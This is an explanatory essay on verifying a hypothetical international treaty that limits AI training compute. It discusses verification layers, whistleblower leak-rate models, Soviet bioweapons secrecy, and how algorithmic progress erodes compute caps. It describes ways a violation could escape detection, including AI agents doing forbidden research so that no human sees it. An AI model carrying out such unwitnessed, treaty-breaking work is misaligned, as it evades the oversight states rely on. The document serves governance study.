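# AI treaty violations that would leave no human insider witness

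## What an AI treaty would restrict and how insiders would help verify it

An AI treaty would be a binding agreement between states to limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build. No such treaty exists, but researchers have drafted the text of one and worked out in some detail how countries that distrust each other could check compliance, known in arms control as verification. Their plans rely partly on insiders, such as engineers or officials, telling somebody outside when their employer breaks the rules. An insider witness is a person inside a lab, data center or government programme who sees a breach, recognises it as one and could report it. Some breaches, called no-witness violations here, would probably have no such witness apart from the people who ordered them.

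### The politics in late 2026

Insiders who would have to witness treaty violations have asked for some of the tools a treaty would need. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories wanted the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary, which is a much more limited request than slowing down now.

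On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The companies promise four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and no foreign state is a party to it.

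States have agreed to even less with one another. The United States and China agreed in September to open a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary said afterwards the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That understanding covers the use of AI in war but doesn't restrict what AI systems anyone may train.

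### Training, FLOP and thresholds

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training finds good values for them. A computer gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words of text. The first stage, pre-training, gives the model its general abilities. Post-training then adapts it, for example to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering.

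All of this is arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Engineers estimate this total with a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 1.7 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^12 operations, or roughly 10^24 FLOP.

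A compute threshold is an amount of training compute or chip capacity above which a rule applies. Lawmakers already use such thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then test the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and requires developers above it to publish and report certain information. Neither law forbids a training run because of its size.

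Counting operations is an odd way to regulate danger, and the people who propose it mostly know this. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the size of a pre-training run is only sometimes a proxy for risk. The method is attractive because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which outsiders have some hope of finding and counting.

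### A draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods could cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is missing and that their numbers are best guesses. Their draft is still a useful running example because it is unusually specific, so one can ask what would violate it.

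The treaty's central rule bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs permission. The developer shows its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Post-training of existing models has a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them have parameters that anyone can download. States cannot recall those models, but they could limit how much people improve them.

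The ceiling is deliberately low. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The draft would have outlawed both. Neither reaches the European threshold, and gpt-oss-120B's training run would have to be twenty times larger to reach California's.

Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents, the H100 being a widely used Nvidia chip, must be in a facility that the state has declared. Each state also gives the coalition's technical body a register of these clusters, with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and updates it every 90 days. The threshold of 16 fits the limits on training. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and about twice as many in 8-bit arithmetic, but a realistic training run achieves perhaps half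 the peak rate. Using 8-bit arithmetic, 16 chips would therefore deliver about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. An unregistered cluster of that size could pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24.

The draft also restricts research, since better algorithms can make models more capable without extra compute. The restrictions cover work on more efficient training methods for general-purpose models, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Training runs in the monitored band may use only techniques from an approved list. Applied work, such as drug discovery or robotics, is unrestricted as long as it does not advance general ability.

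### Four kinds of obligation

These provisions regulate different things, which affects who could notice a breach. Limits on compute cap an input, whether FLOP per run or chips per cluster. Limits on capability cap what the resulting model can do, regardless of the inputs. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by capability, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Their draft does contain one capability limit, a ban on superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It also lets the technical body pause a monitored run that shows worrying abilities. Limits on research restrict which methods people may investigate. Duties to declare truthfully require the registers and the reports on training runs to be accurate.

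A lab can keep three of these obligations and break the fourth. The table's invented cases use the draft's numbers and assume a capability limit somewhat stricter than a ban on superintelligence.

| Conduct | Compute | Capability | Research | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, openly and with approved methods; the model is mediocre | Breach | Complies | Complies | Complies |
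| Trains at 9 × 10^23 FLOP with permission and approved methods; the model is dangerously able | Complies | Breach | Complies | Complies |
| Tries a far more efficient training algorithm on eight H100s, using less than 10^22 FLOP | Complies | Complies | Breach | Complies |
| Registers 900 of the 1,000 chips in a declared hall and leaves the other 100 switched off | Complies | Complies | Complies | Breach |

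A lab could break the treaty by producing a dangerously capable model even if everyone there did what the inspectors had approved. Nobody can know of the breach until somebody tests the model, so insiders can't report it before then.

Some conduct is hard to classify. Scher and colleagues mention that a new way of prompting (wording the instructions to a finished model) could make an old model much better at some critical task. No training takes place, so the FLOP count does not change. Their definition of frontier methods leaves out prompting, but their commentary on the research limits includes advances in the algorithms for running a model. An employee who found such a prompting method could not easily say whether using it was a violation.

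### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, divide verification into four claims that an outside party has to confirm: the declared models and their outputs came from the declared work; those models and outputs have the properties the rules require; the known data centers did no other work; and nobody is hiding further data centers or large scattered stocks of chips. A cheat will target whichever claim is easiest to fake, so verification is roughly as strong as its weakest check.

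To confirm these claims, they propose six layers of verification, each of which they think could verify compliance on its own if fully built. Three are technical. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips run. Network taps could intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the workload the operator has declared. Analog sensors such as power meters could show how much computing a data center did in total, while trusted machines elsewhere repeat samples of the declared work. The on-chip features could give the clearest view but might require owners to replace insecure chips, whereas some taps and sensors could be added to existing hardware. All of this needs substantial research first, and until then a determined state could probably get around it.

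The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence gathering. They have precedents, and states could start using them with little preparation. Their effectiveness is unclear, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge.

Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for computing that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. The draft agreement's 10^24 ban would also cover much smaller projects, since 2,000 H100s could reach that threshold in about six days at the per-chip speed assumed earlier. Verifying a threshold that low would require the layers to do more than Baker and colleagues claim they can. They also doubt that the layers based on people would work for small deployments of powerful models, because so few people need to take part.

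### What whistleblowers add

A whistleblower programme needs a safe channel, legal protection and someone who can act on reports, for example by requesting a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site). It needs no new hardware. Scher and colleagues would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials, along with their families, void any non-disclosure agreement that prevented reporting, and offer asylum. They see a gap in the nuclear precedent because international safeguards encourage internal reporting but don't protect informants from their own governments.

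People can also reveal intent. A colleague may know what management plans to do next month and why, whereas a power meter records only what a chip has already done. The draft agreement protects people who report violations that are still only planned. Knowing intent also helps explain ambiguous findings. The hundred unregistered chips in the table would look the same whether they were a clerical error or a reserve for a secret run, but someone who was in the relevant meeting could tell which.

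Researchers disagree about how much verification can rely on insider testimony. Scher and Thiergart judged whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective for a wide range of claims, from development practices to chip production. Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. The second view seems more useful because it implies that testimony will work better for some obligations than for others. A hidden data center with thousands of chips needs builders, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might report it.

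Forbidden research may need very few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 research staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier work. They see this as an advantage, because a small community is easier to interview and track. But they also accept that a project on an alternative approach to AI might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. Chip registers and power meters would do little to detect such a project, so the treaty would depend most on insiders when there might be only three or four of them, all of whom had chosen to take part.

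## What must be true for an insider to become a witness

Someone who works near a breach becomes a witness only if they see the act, recognise it as a breach, hold evidence that others can check, and are willing and able to report it. Some secrets have lasted for years because just one of these conditions was not met.

### The four conditions

The most basic condition is that the insider sees the violation, and secretive organisations work hard to keep staff from seeing it. If a lab keeps a project on one locked floor, the rest of the staff can't report it, however much they would disapprove.

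An insider can recognise a breach only if they know both the rule and the surrounding facts. If the operator of a data hall registers only 900 of its 1,000 chips, the technician who installed the chips has probably never read the register, and the clerk who filed it has never been inside the hall to see that there are more than 900. Neither has reason to suspect a violation.

People can also see everything that is happening and not recognise it as wrong. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, while hiding the diagnosis from them and withholding treatment, even after penicillin became available. The researchers published their findings in medical journals throughout. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that many of those involved apparently went on believing the study was justified.

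Evidence matters because an accusation alone is easy to ignore. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the US National Security Agency (NSA) access to vast amounts of data. Congress took an interest but did little. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised concerns without much effect. The surveillance became an acknowledged fact only in 2013, when Edward Snowden released documents that proved it. Hagen concludes that this proof set Snowden apart. Informants under a treaty could need less evidence than press sources do, since inspectors could check a claim themselves and might need only the address of a hidden data center.

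Finally, the person has to be willing and able to report. The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members lose little and gain a lot by leaving it. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* applies this idea to Snowden, who plainly lost a lot. So did Frederic Whitehurst, a scientist at the FBI's crime laboratory who wrote hundreds of letters to superiors about unsound forensic tests. Whitehurst lost the job after going to the Justice Department and waited about ten years to be vindicated.

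These conditions define a no-witness violation more exactly as a breach that everyone except those who ordered it either doesn't see or doesn't recognise. The definition leaves out evidence and willingness because a treaty can address both. Inspectors can gather proof and whistleblower protections can make reporting less dangerous, but neither helps an employee who doesn't know there is anything to report.

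### A simple model of reporting

A short formula shows how much depends on the number of people who know:

L = 1 − exp(−n × p × t)

L is the probability that at least one person reports the breach within t years. The number n counts the people who have seen and recognised the breach and can back up what they say, and p is the yearly rate at which each of them reports. Each person stays silent for t years with probability exp(−pt). If all n people decide independently, they all stay silent with probability exp(−npt), so L = 1 − exp(−npt). Baker and colleagues write that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices, which are in effect n and p.

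Suppose p is 1%. If 500 people know, the chance of a report within a year is about 99%. If four people know, it is about 4%, and only 33% over ten years. For an even chance of a report within a year, each of the four would need a rate of about 17%, which seems high for people who chose to take part.

The same numbers determine how reassuring silence should be. Suppose an inspector initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab is cheating. If cheating would require 500 knowing staff, each with a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, a year without reports should lower that estimate to about 0.2%. If it would require only four, the estimate should fall only to about 19%.

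### How often people report

The 1% is only an illustration. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate the real rate from three secrets that insiders exposed, to test popular conspiracy theories such as a faked moon landing. For each secret, Grimes took the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure, assumed the chance of exposure by then was at least one half, and solved for p.

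PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme, involved up to 30,000 people over six years and gave the lowest rate, about 4 in a million per person per year. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people over 25 years, gave nearly the same rate. The FBI laboratory, with 500 people over six years, gave about 245 in a million. With the lowest and highest rates, the formula above gives much less comforting results than it does with 1%.

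| Yearly rate per person | 4 people, 1 year | 4 people, 10 years | 500 people, 1 year | 500 people, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (illustration) | 4% | 33% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.0245% (FBI laboratory) | 0.1% | 1% | 12% | 71% |
| 0.000409% (PRISM) | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

At the PRISM rate, about 170,000 people would have to know of a breach for there to be an even chance that one of them reports it within a year, and no AI lab employs that many researchers.

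Grimes's own formula is slightly different. It uses the probability of at least one leak in a year, 1 − (1 − p)^n, as the yearly rate of leaks, which therefore can never exceed one. For 500 people at 1%, this gives a 63% chance of exposure in the first year instead of 99%. It also implies, oddly, that any secret takes at least about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure, however many people share it. At the low rates Grimes estimated, the two formulas give nearly the same answers for groups of a few hundred.

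The estimates have more serious problems, which bias them in different directions. All three cases are secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't, so, as Hagen argues, the sample may make people look more likely to reveal secrets than they are. The headcounts have the opposite effect, because the figure of 30,000 was the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 300 had known, the same calculation would give a rate a hundred times higher.

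Grimes deliberately chose large headcounts, which lower p. A low p favours the conspirators, so if a theory looks implausible even then, the case against it is strong. For someone designing a treaty, the same choice makes the lowest estimate of p pessimistic.

Hagen also rejects Grimes's assumption that a single leak is enough to expose a secret, since Klein, Drake and Binney all spoke before Snowden did. The PRISM rate therefore measures successful exposures, which are rarer than attempts to report. A treaty body that followed up weak tips might expose secrets more often than that. On the other hand, Grimes counted the Tuskegee secret from 1947, when doctors were withholding a known cure. Hagen thinks the count should start in 1932, which would lower the Tuskegee rate by more than a third.

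The equations also contained an error. A reader, nmrqip (2016), noticed in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that for shrinking groups, the calculated chance that a secret had come out fell over time, as if the public could forget it. Grimes (2016) fixed the equations in *Correction*. The results for groups of constant size, including the three estimated rates, did not change.

Three cases whose rates differ by a factor of 60 can't establish a general value for p, and basing a treaty on any of these numbers would be unwise. The effect of n is more certain. If everyone has the same rate, whatever it is, 500 people will produce reports 125 times as often as four. Grimes also suspected that secrets last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet. Ross observes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments of this type cannot rule out a small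 conspiracy that never needs to recruit anyone else.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The formula also assumes that people act independently. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, explicitly models leaks as independent events in a process without memory. This assumption is a poor fit for one of the largest known treaty violations.

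The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of biological weapons, came into force in March 1975. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union had helped to negotiate the treaty and was in breach from the first day. Its programme spread across 40 to 50 facilities. Ken Alibek, a former senior manager, estimated that it employed about 70,000 people (*Bioweapons from Russia*, Issues in Science and Technology). Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The first defector from the programme, the institute director Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain only in October 1989.

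If 70,000 people had known about the violation throughout those years, a 1% rate would have meant 700 reports a year. Even at the PRISM rate, the first report would have been expected after three or four years on average, and the chance of no report before October 1989 would have been under 2%.

Part of the explanation is that far fewer than 70,000 people knew. Biopreparat, the nominally civilian arm of the programme, had about 9,000 scientists and engineers among its 40,000 staff. If only those scientists and engineers had known, a silence of that length would have been slightly more likely than not at the PRISM rate. The state did try to limit how many people knew. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a special clearance for the programme and stricter secrecy than nuclear weapons had, because this work was illegal. Biopreparat's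 own managers were not cleared to know how the army meant to use what they made. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), Alibek recalls carrying two internal passports, one of which identified him as a civilian, and being warned to watch what he said to junior staff.

But thousands of scientists did know that they were working on weapons, and the state kept them quiet too. Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed former scientists from the secret laboratories and learned that all of them had attended briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB told them that the United States was running an offensive programme, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. In fact, the United States had ended its programme in 1969. Some of the scientists found the briefings crude, according to Zilinskas. Others may well have believed them, which would have let them think of their work as self-defence.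 Alibek, who had trained as a doctor, writes that for a long time he saw no conflict between his oath to preserve life and preparing for mass killing.

Anyone who did object had no inspectors to approach, because the negotiators had dropped on-site verification from the British draft of the convention. In practice, they had to flee the country to tell the outside world.

Fear and propaganda of this kind affect all employees at once, so their decisions to report are not independent. Suppose there are 500 employees, and it is equally likely that each has a 1% chance of reporting within a year or that repression has reduced everyone's chance to zero. The chance of at least one report that year is then about 50%. It is still about 50% with 5,000 employees, because extra staff make no difference if nobody dares to speak. An analyst who assumed that each of the 500 employees had an independent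 0.5% chance, the average of the two cases, would have calculated a 92% chance of a report. The same effect could occur in an AI lab without any secret police if the staff became convinced that a rival country was already cheating.

The pressures that keep insiders silent can also ease for many of them at once. Pasechnik defected as the Soviet system was weakening. Alibek followed in 1992, after it had collapsed, and some scientists who stayed in Russia began to publish or give interviews. But the army's side of the programme, with roughly 15,000 employees, remained closed. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that none of the military officers and officials who ran the programme had spoken about it, except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

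Testimony also did not stop the violation quickly. Britain and the United States confronted Moscow in March 1990, and senior officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev kept denying that the programme existed, although Leitenberg finds proof in Politburo documents that he knew about it. Russia admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

By the definition above, this was not a no-witness violation, because thousands of people saw it and many must have understood what it was. Even when a large staff knows about a violation, that does not guarantee that anyone will come forward. The Soviet state had to spend heavily on secrecy and intimidation to keep its staff silent. A government or company could avoid that expense by arranging its breach so that nobody saw or recognised it.

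### Four ways for the witness to disappear

An AI developer could reach that position in several ways, some of which don't require a plan to deceive. The table gives an example of each and the condition that fails. In the case of the tiny circle, the few people inside see and recognise the breach, but they ordered it and would incriminate themselves by reporting it.

| How the witness disappears | Example | Condition that fails |
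|---|---|---|
| No forbidden act occurs | Better algorithms push a model past a capability limit under honestly declared compute | Seeing: every step is permitted, so there is no forbidden act to see |
| Each part looks lawful | A developer declares one large training run as many small ones | Recognising: staff see their own part, which breaks no rule |
| The circle is tiny | A few executives agree on a false declaration | Seeing: nobody outside the circle knows that the declaration is false |
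| AI agents do the work | Automated research takes the place of staff | Seeing: no employee is there to observe the forbidden work |

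## Capability gains from better algorithms under honestly declared compute

A lab can declare all its chips and training runs truthfully, stay under every compute threshold and still build a more capable model each year if its researchers keep finding better algorithms. Ordinary AI research already produces such improvements, so a treaty that limits only compute would restrain capability less each year.

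### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, relative to a reference year. Multiplying it by physical training compute gives effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP and algorithmic efficiency then triples every year. After two years, efficiency has risen ninefold, so a run at the cap yields a model that would have needed 9 × 10^25 FLOP when the treaty began. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. In general, if efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the cap has to shrink by a factor of g^t over t years.

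*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms, which together raise effective compute about 11-fold a year. A treaty that froze hardware and spending would still leave the threefold yearly growth from algorithms.

A strict treaty would probably also slow algorithmic progress. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) assumes that software would improve by 50% a year under the draft agreement of Scher and colleagues. The draft is meant to stop algorithmic progress completely, but Rahman, who corresponded with its drafters, thinks a partial reduction is more realistic. At 50% a year, software would improve about fivefold in four years. A lab that obeyed the draft's ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP could then match a model that once took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the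 training compute of gpt-oss-120B.

The threshold for registering chips weakens in the same way. After four years of 50% annual growth, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need less than five months to match a 10^24 FLOP model, down from about two years.

### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how much compute each year's methods needed to predict text equally well. The requirement halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to performance than better algorithms.

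Over the whole period, Ho's estimate compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced it. They took a small modern model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer that language models use today, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Other researchers' estimates for methods outside the experiments added less than another factor of ten, so most of the 22,000-fold gain was still unexplained.

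Gundlach and colleagues think the rest appears only in larger models. When they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold at an easy accuracy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to a typical notable training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the Transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against data. For tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over a decade might be only 20-fold. The 3,360-fold figure is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had 29 million parameters.

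If the gains do depend on scale, a treaty that stops compute from growing may also slow algorithmic progress, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. But the draft agreement's ban at 10^24 FLOP would still allow runs almost 80 times larger than their 2023 benchmark, so labs could still use every gain in the study. The ban would hold back only methods that need runs above that limit to produce gains.

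*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which compute limits the gains from better algorithms. In its model, capability equals the quality of the algorithms, A, multiplied by training compute, T, but only until A catches up with T. If T stops growing, capability eventually stops at T². The paper also raises the objection that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large runs because compute was growing. Under a freeze, they would have good reason to look for algorithms suited to small runs, and it is hard to tell from years of rapid compute growth how many they would find.

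According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), the compute that different developers need for the same capability also varies, by a factor of up to 61. In the same study, algorithmic progress shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold, while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. Technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, where companies fit existing abilities into smaller and cheaper models. Under a cap on compute, that would be the main kind of progress left.

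Broader estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. That figure measures money rather than training FLOP, so it also reflects cheaper chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an earlier study of models with downloadable parameters, which attributed about 1.3-fold a year of such price falls to hardware and about 3-fold to algorithms.

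### What the companies disclosed in late 2026

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. They included models that had advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These compute totals include post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

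McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI took over more of the research. Many leading models may fall below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The draft agreement leaves a larger margin by banning training above 10^24 FLOP. But if a frontier model takes 10^26 FLOP today and efficiency triples each year, an equally good model could be trained below that limit in a little over four years.

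Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If an H100 costs $2 per hour and runs at half its peak 16-bit speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $110 million, or roughly 1% of that quarter's spending. A limit on single training runs would therefore not restrict most of a company's computing, including the experiments that produce better algorithms.

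OpenAI released a different measurement in November, the pre-training loss of 13 of its models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. More compute and better algorithms both reduce loss, so the loss curve cannot show how much each contributed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) also mentions a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts that it is.

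Companies still closely guard the details of their algorithmic progress. METR, an independent evaluator, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. According to AP's (2026) summary of the result, Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. A treaty body seeking the current rate of algorithmic progress would be asking for the same information.

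### Gains after pre-training

When lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 article by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI. Developers have since found large gains outside pre-training, including from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's o1 probably had the same pre-training as its predecessor, GPT-4o, followed by reinforcement learning to reason at length. At its highest reasoning setting, o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o.

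Epoch AI's writers guess that o1's extra training took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training. The draft agreement caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for a whole training run. A lab that had pre-trained a model close to the limit could therefore add o1-style training in the same proportion without exceeding either limit, though it would still need approval for the methods.

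In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. Rules that count only the student's training leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Under the draft agreement, the teacher could be one of the 50 to 100 existing models above 10^24 FLOP, unless the list of approved techniques ruled that out. Labs also train models on text written by other models. The EU counts the compute used to generate such text, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not.

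A finished model can also improve without further training. Developers can let it reason for longer before it answers, or connect it to tools such as a web browser or a coding environment. Rahman notes that extra computing at the time of use can substitute for extra training. A training cap does not cover this extra computing, and the operator may be unable to tell it apart from normal service to customers.

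### Why nobody sees a breach

Under a compute cap, capability gains from better algorithms are lawful. If an engineer told the treaty body that the lab's latest run at 10^25 FLOP had nine times the effective compute of its first, the engineer would be describing compliance. Protecting whistleblowers does not fix this, because the fault is in the rule.

Under a capability limit, the same gain could be a violation, but the staff would mostly see ordinary research. If ten teams each make training 15% more efficient and their improvements multiply, the total gain is about fourfold, although no team has made a dramatic advance. Even someone who knew all ten results could misjudge the total. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains in their experiments, they got a factor of 21.7, but the combined changes produced a gain of only 7.9 times.

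An important invention can also look unimpressive in its inventors' first small experiments if its benefit depends on scale, and they may move on without realising what they have found. Only the people who test the finished model are likely to learn that its capabilities exceed the treaty's limits, and they may not run the right test.

Asking staff to report any large jump in efficiency would not be enough, because honest employees could disagree about whether the same models showed one. The size of a jump depends on what the models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only part of the model for each word. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against ordinary Transformers.

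A ban on research gives insiders a clearer rule, but the banned research may involve very few insiders. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 inventions behind two leading open models and estimates the computing used in the original research. The inventors of the Transformer trained all their models on a single machine with eight chips, using about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/250 of the draft's monitoring threshold. Eight H100s running at half their peak 16-bit speed could repeat that work in about three hours.

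The members of a small team can keep the central idea in their heads until they want to use it. They are unlikely to report the violation, especially when anyone who did would be confessing to their own part in it.

Some evidence remains. In the draft's monitored band, developers have to show inspectors their code, and the inspectors could recognize a forbidden method in it. The finished model's performance may also be evidence. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the part of an improvement that is not due to extra compute, and inspectors could do the same for a single lab. If its model is far better than would be expected from its declared compute, the lab has either better algorithms or undeclared compute. This is weak evidence on its own, since developers' efficiency can already differ 61-fold.

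### Lowering the threshold

The obvious fix is to lower the compute threshold over time. People who propose compute limits have long expected to need this. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a plan for a single international AI laboratory, recommended a compute cap for everyone else, with the expectation that it would work only until algorithms improved enough to require adjustments. Anthropic has suggested since June 2026 that regulation of large developers should start at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, this tenfold cut offsets about two years of progress.

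How fast a compute cap should fall depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. The table starts from a cap of 10^25 FLOP and shows how low it would have to go to hold capability constant.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap after two years (FLOP) | Cap after four years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Rahman's assumption under a strict treaty) | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.3 × 10^24 | 5.1 × 10^23 |
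| 3-fold (roughly Ho and colleagues) | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold (top of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* range) | 2.8 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^21 |
| 60-fold (highest estimate in *The Closing Window*) | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7.7 × 10^17 |

The last row is probably absurd as a forecast, since a single H100 could perform 7.7 × 10^17 operations in under half an hour. But even the rows for 2.1-fold and 6-fold differ by a factor of more than 60 after four years. The parties would have to agree on a rate while the companies with the best information had commercial reasons to withhold it. If they set the rate too low, capability would keep rising, and if they set it too high, the cap would soon prohibit models that were harmless when the treaty began.

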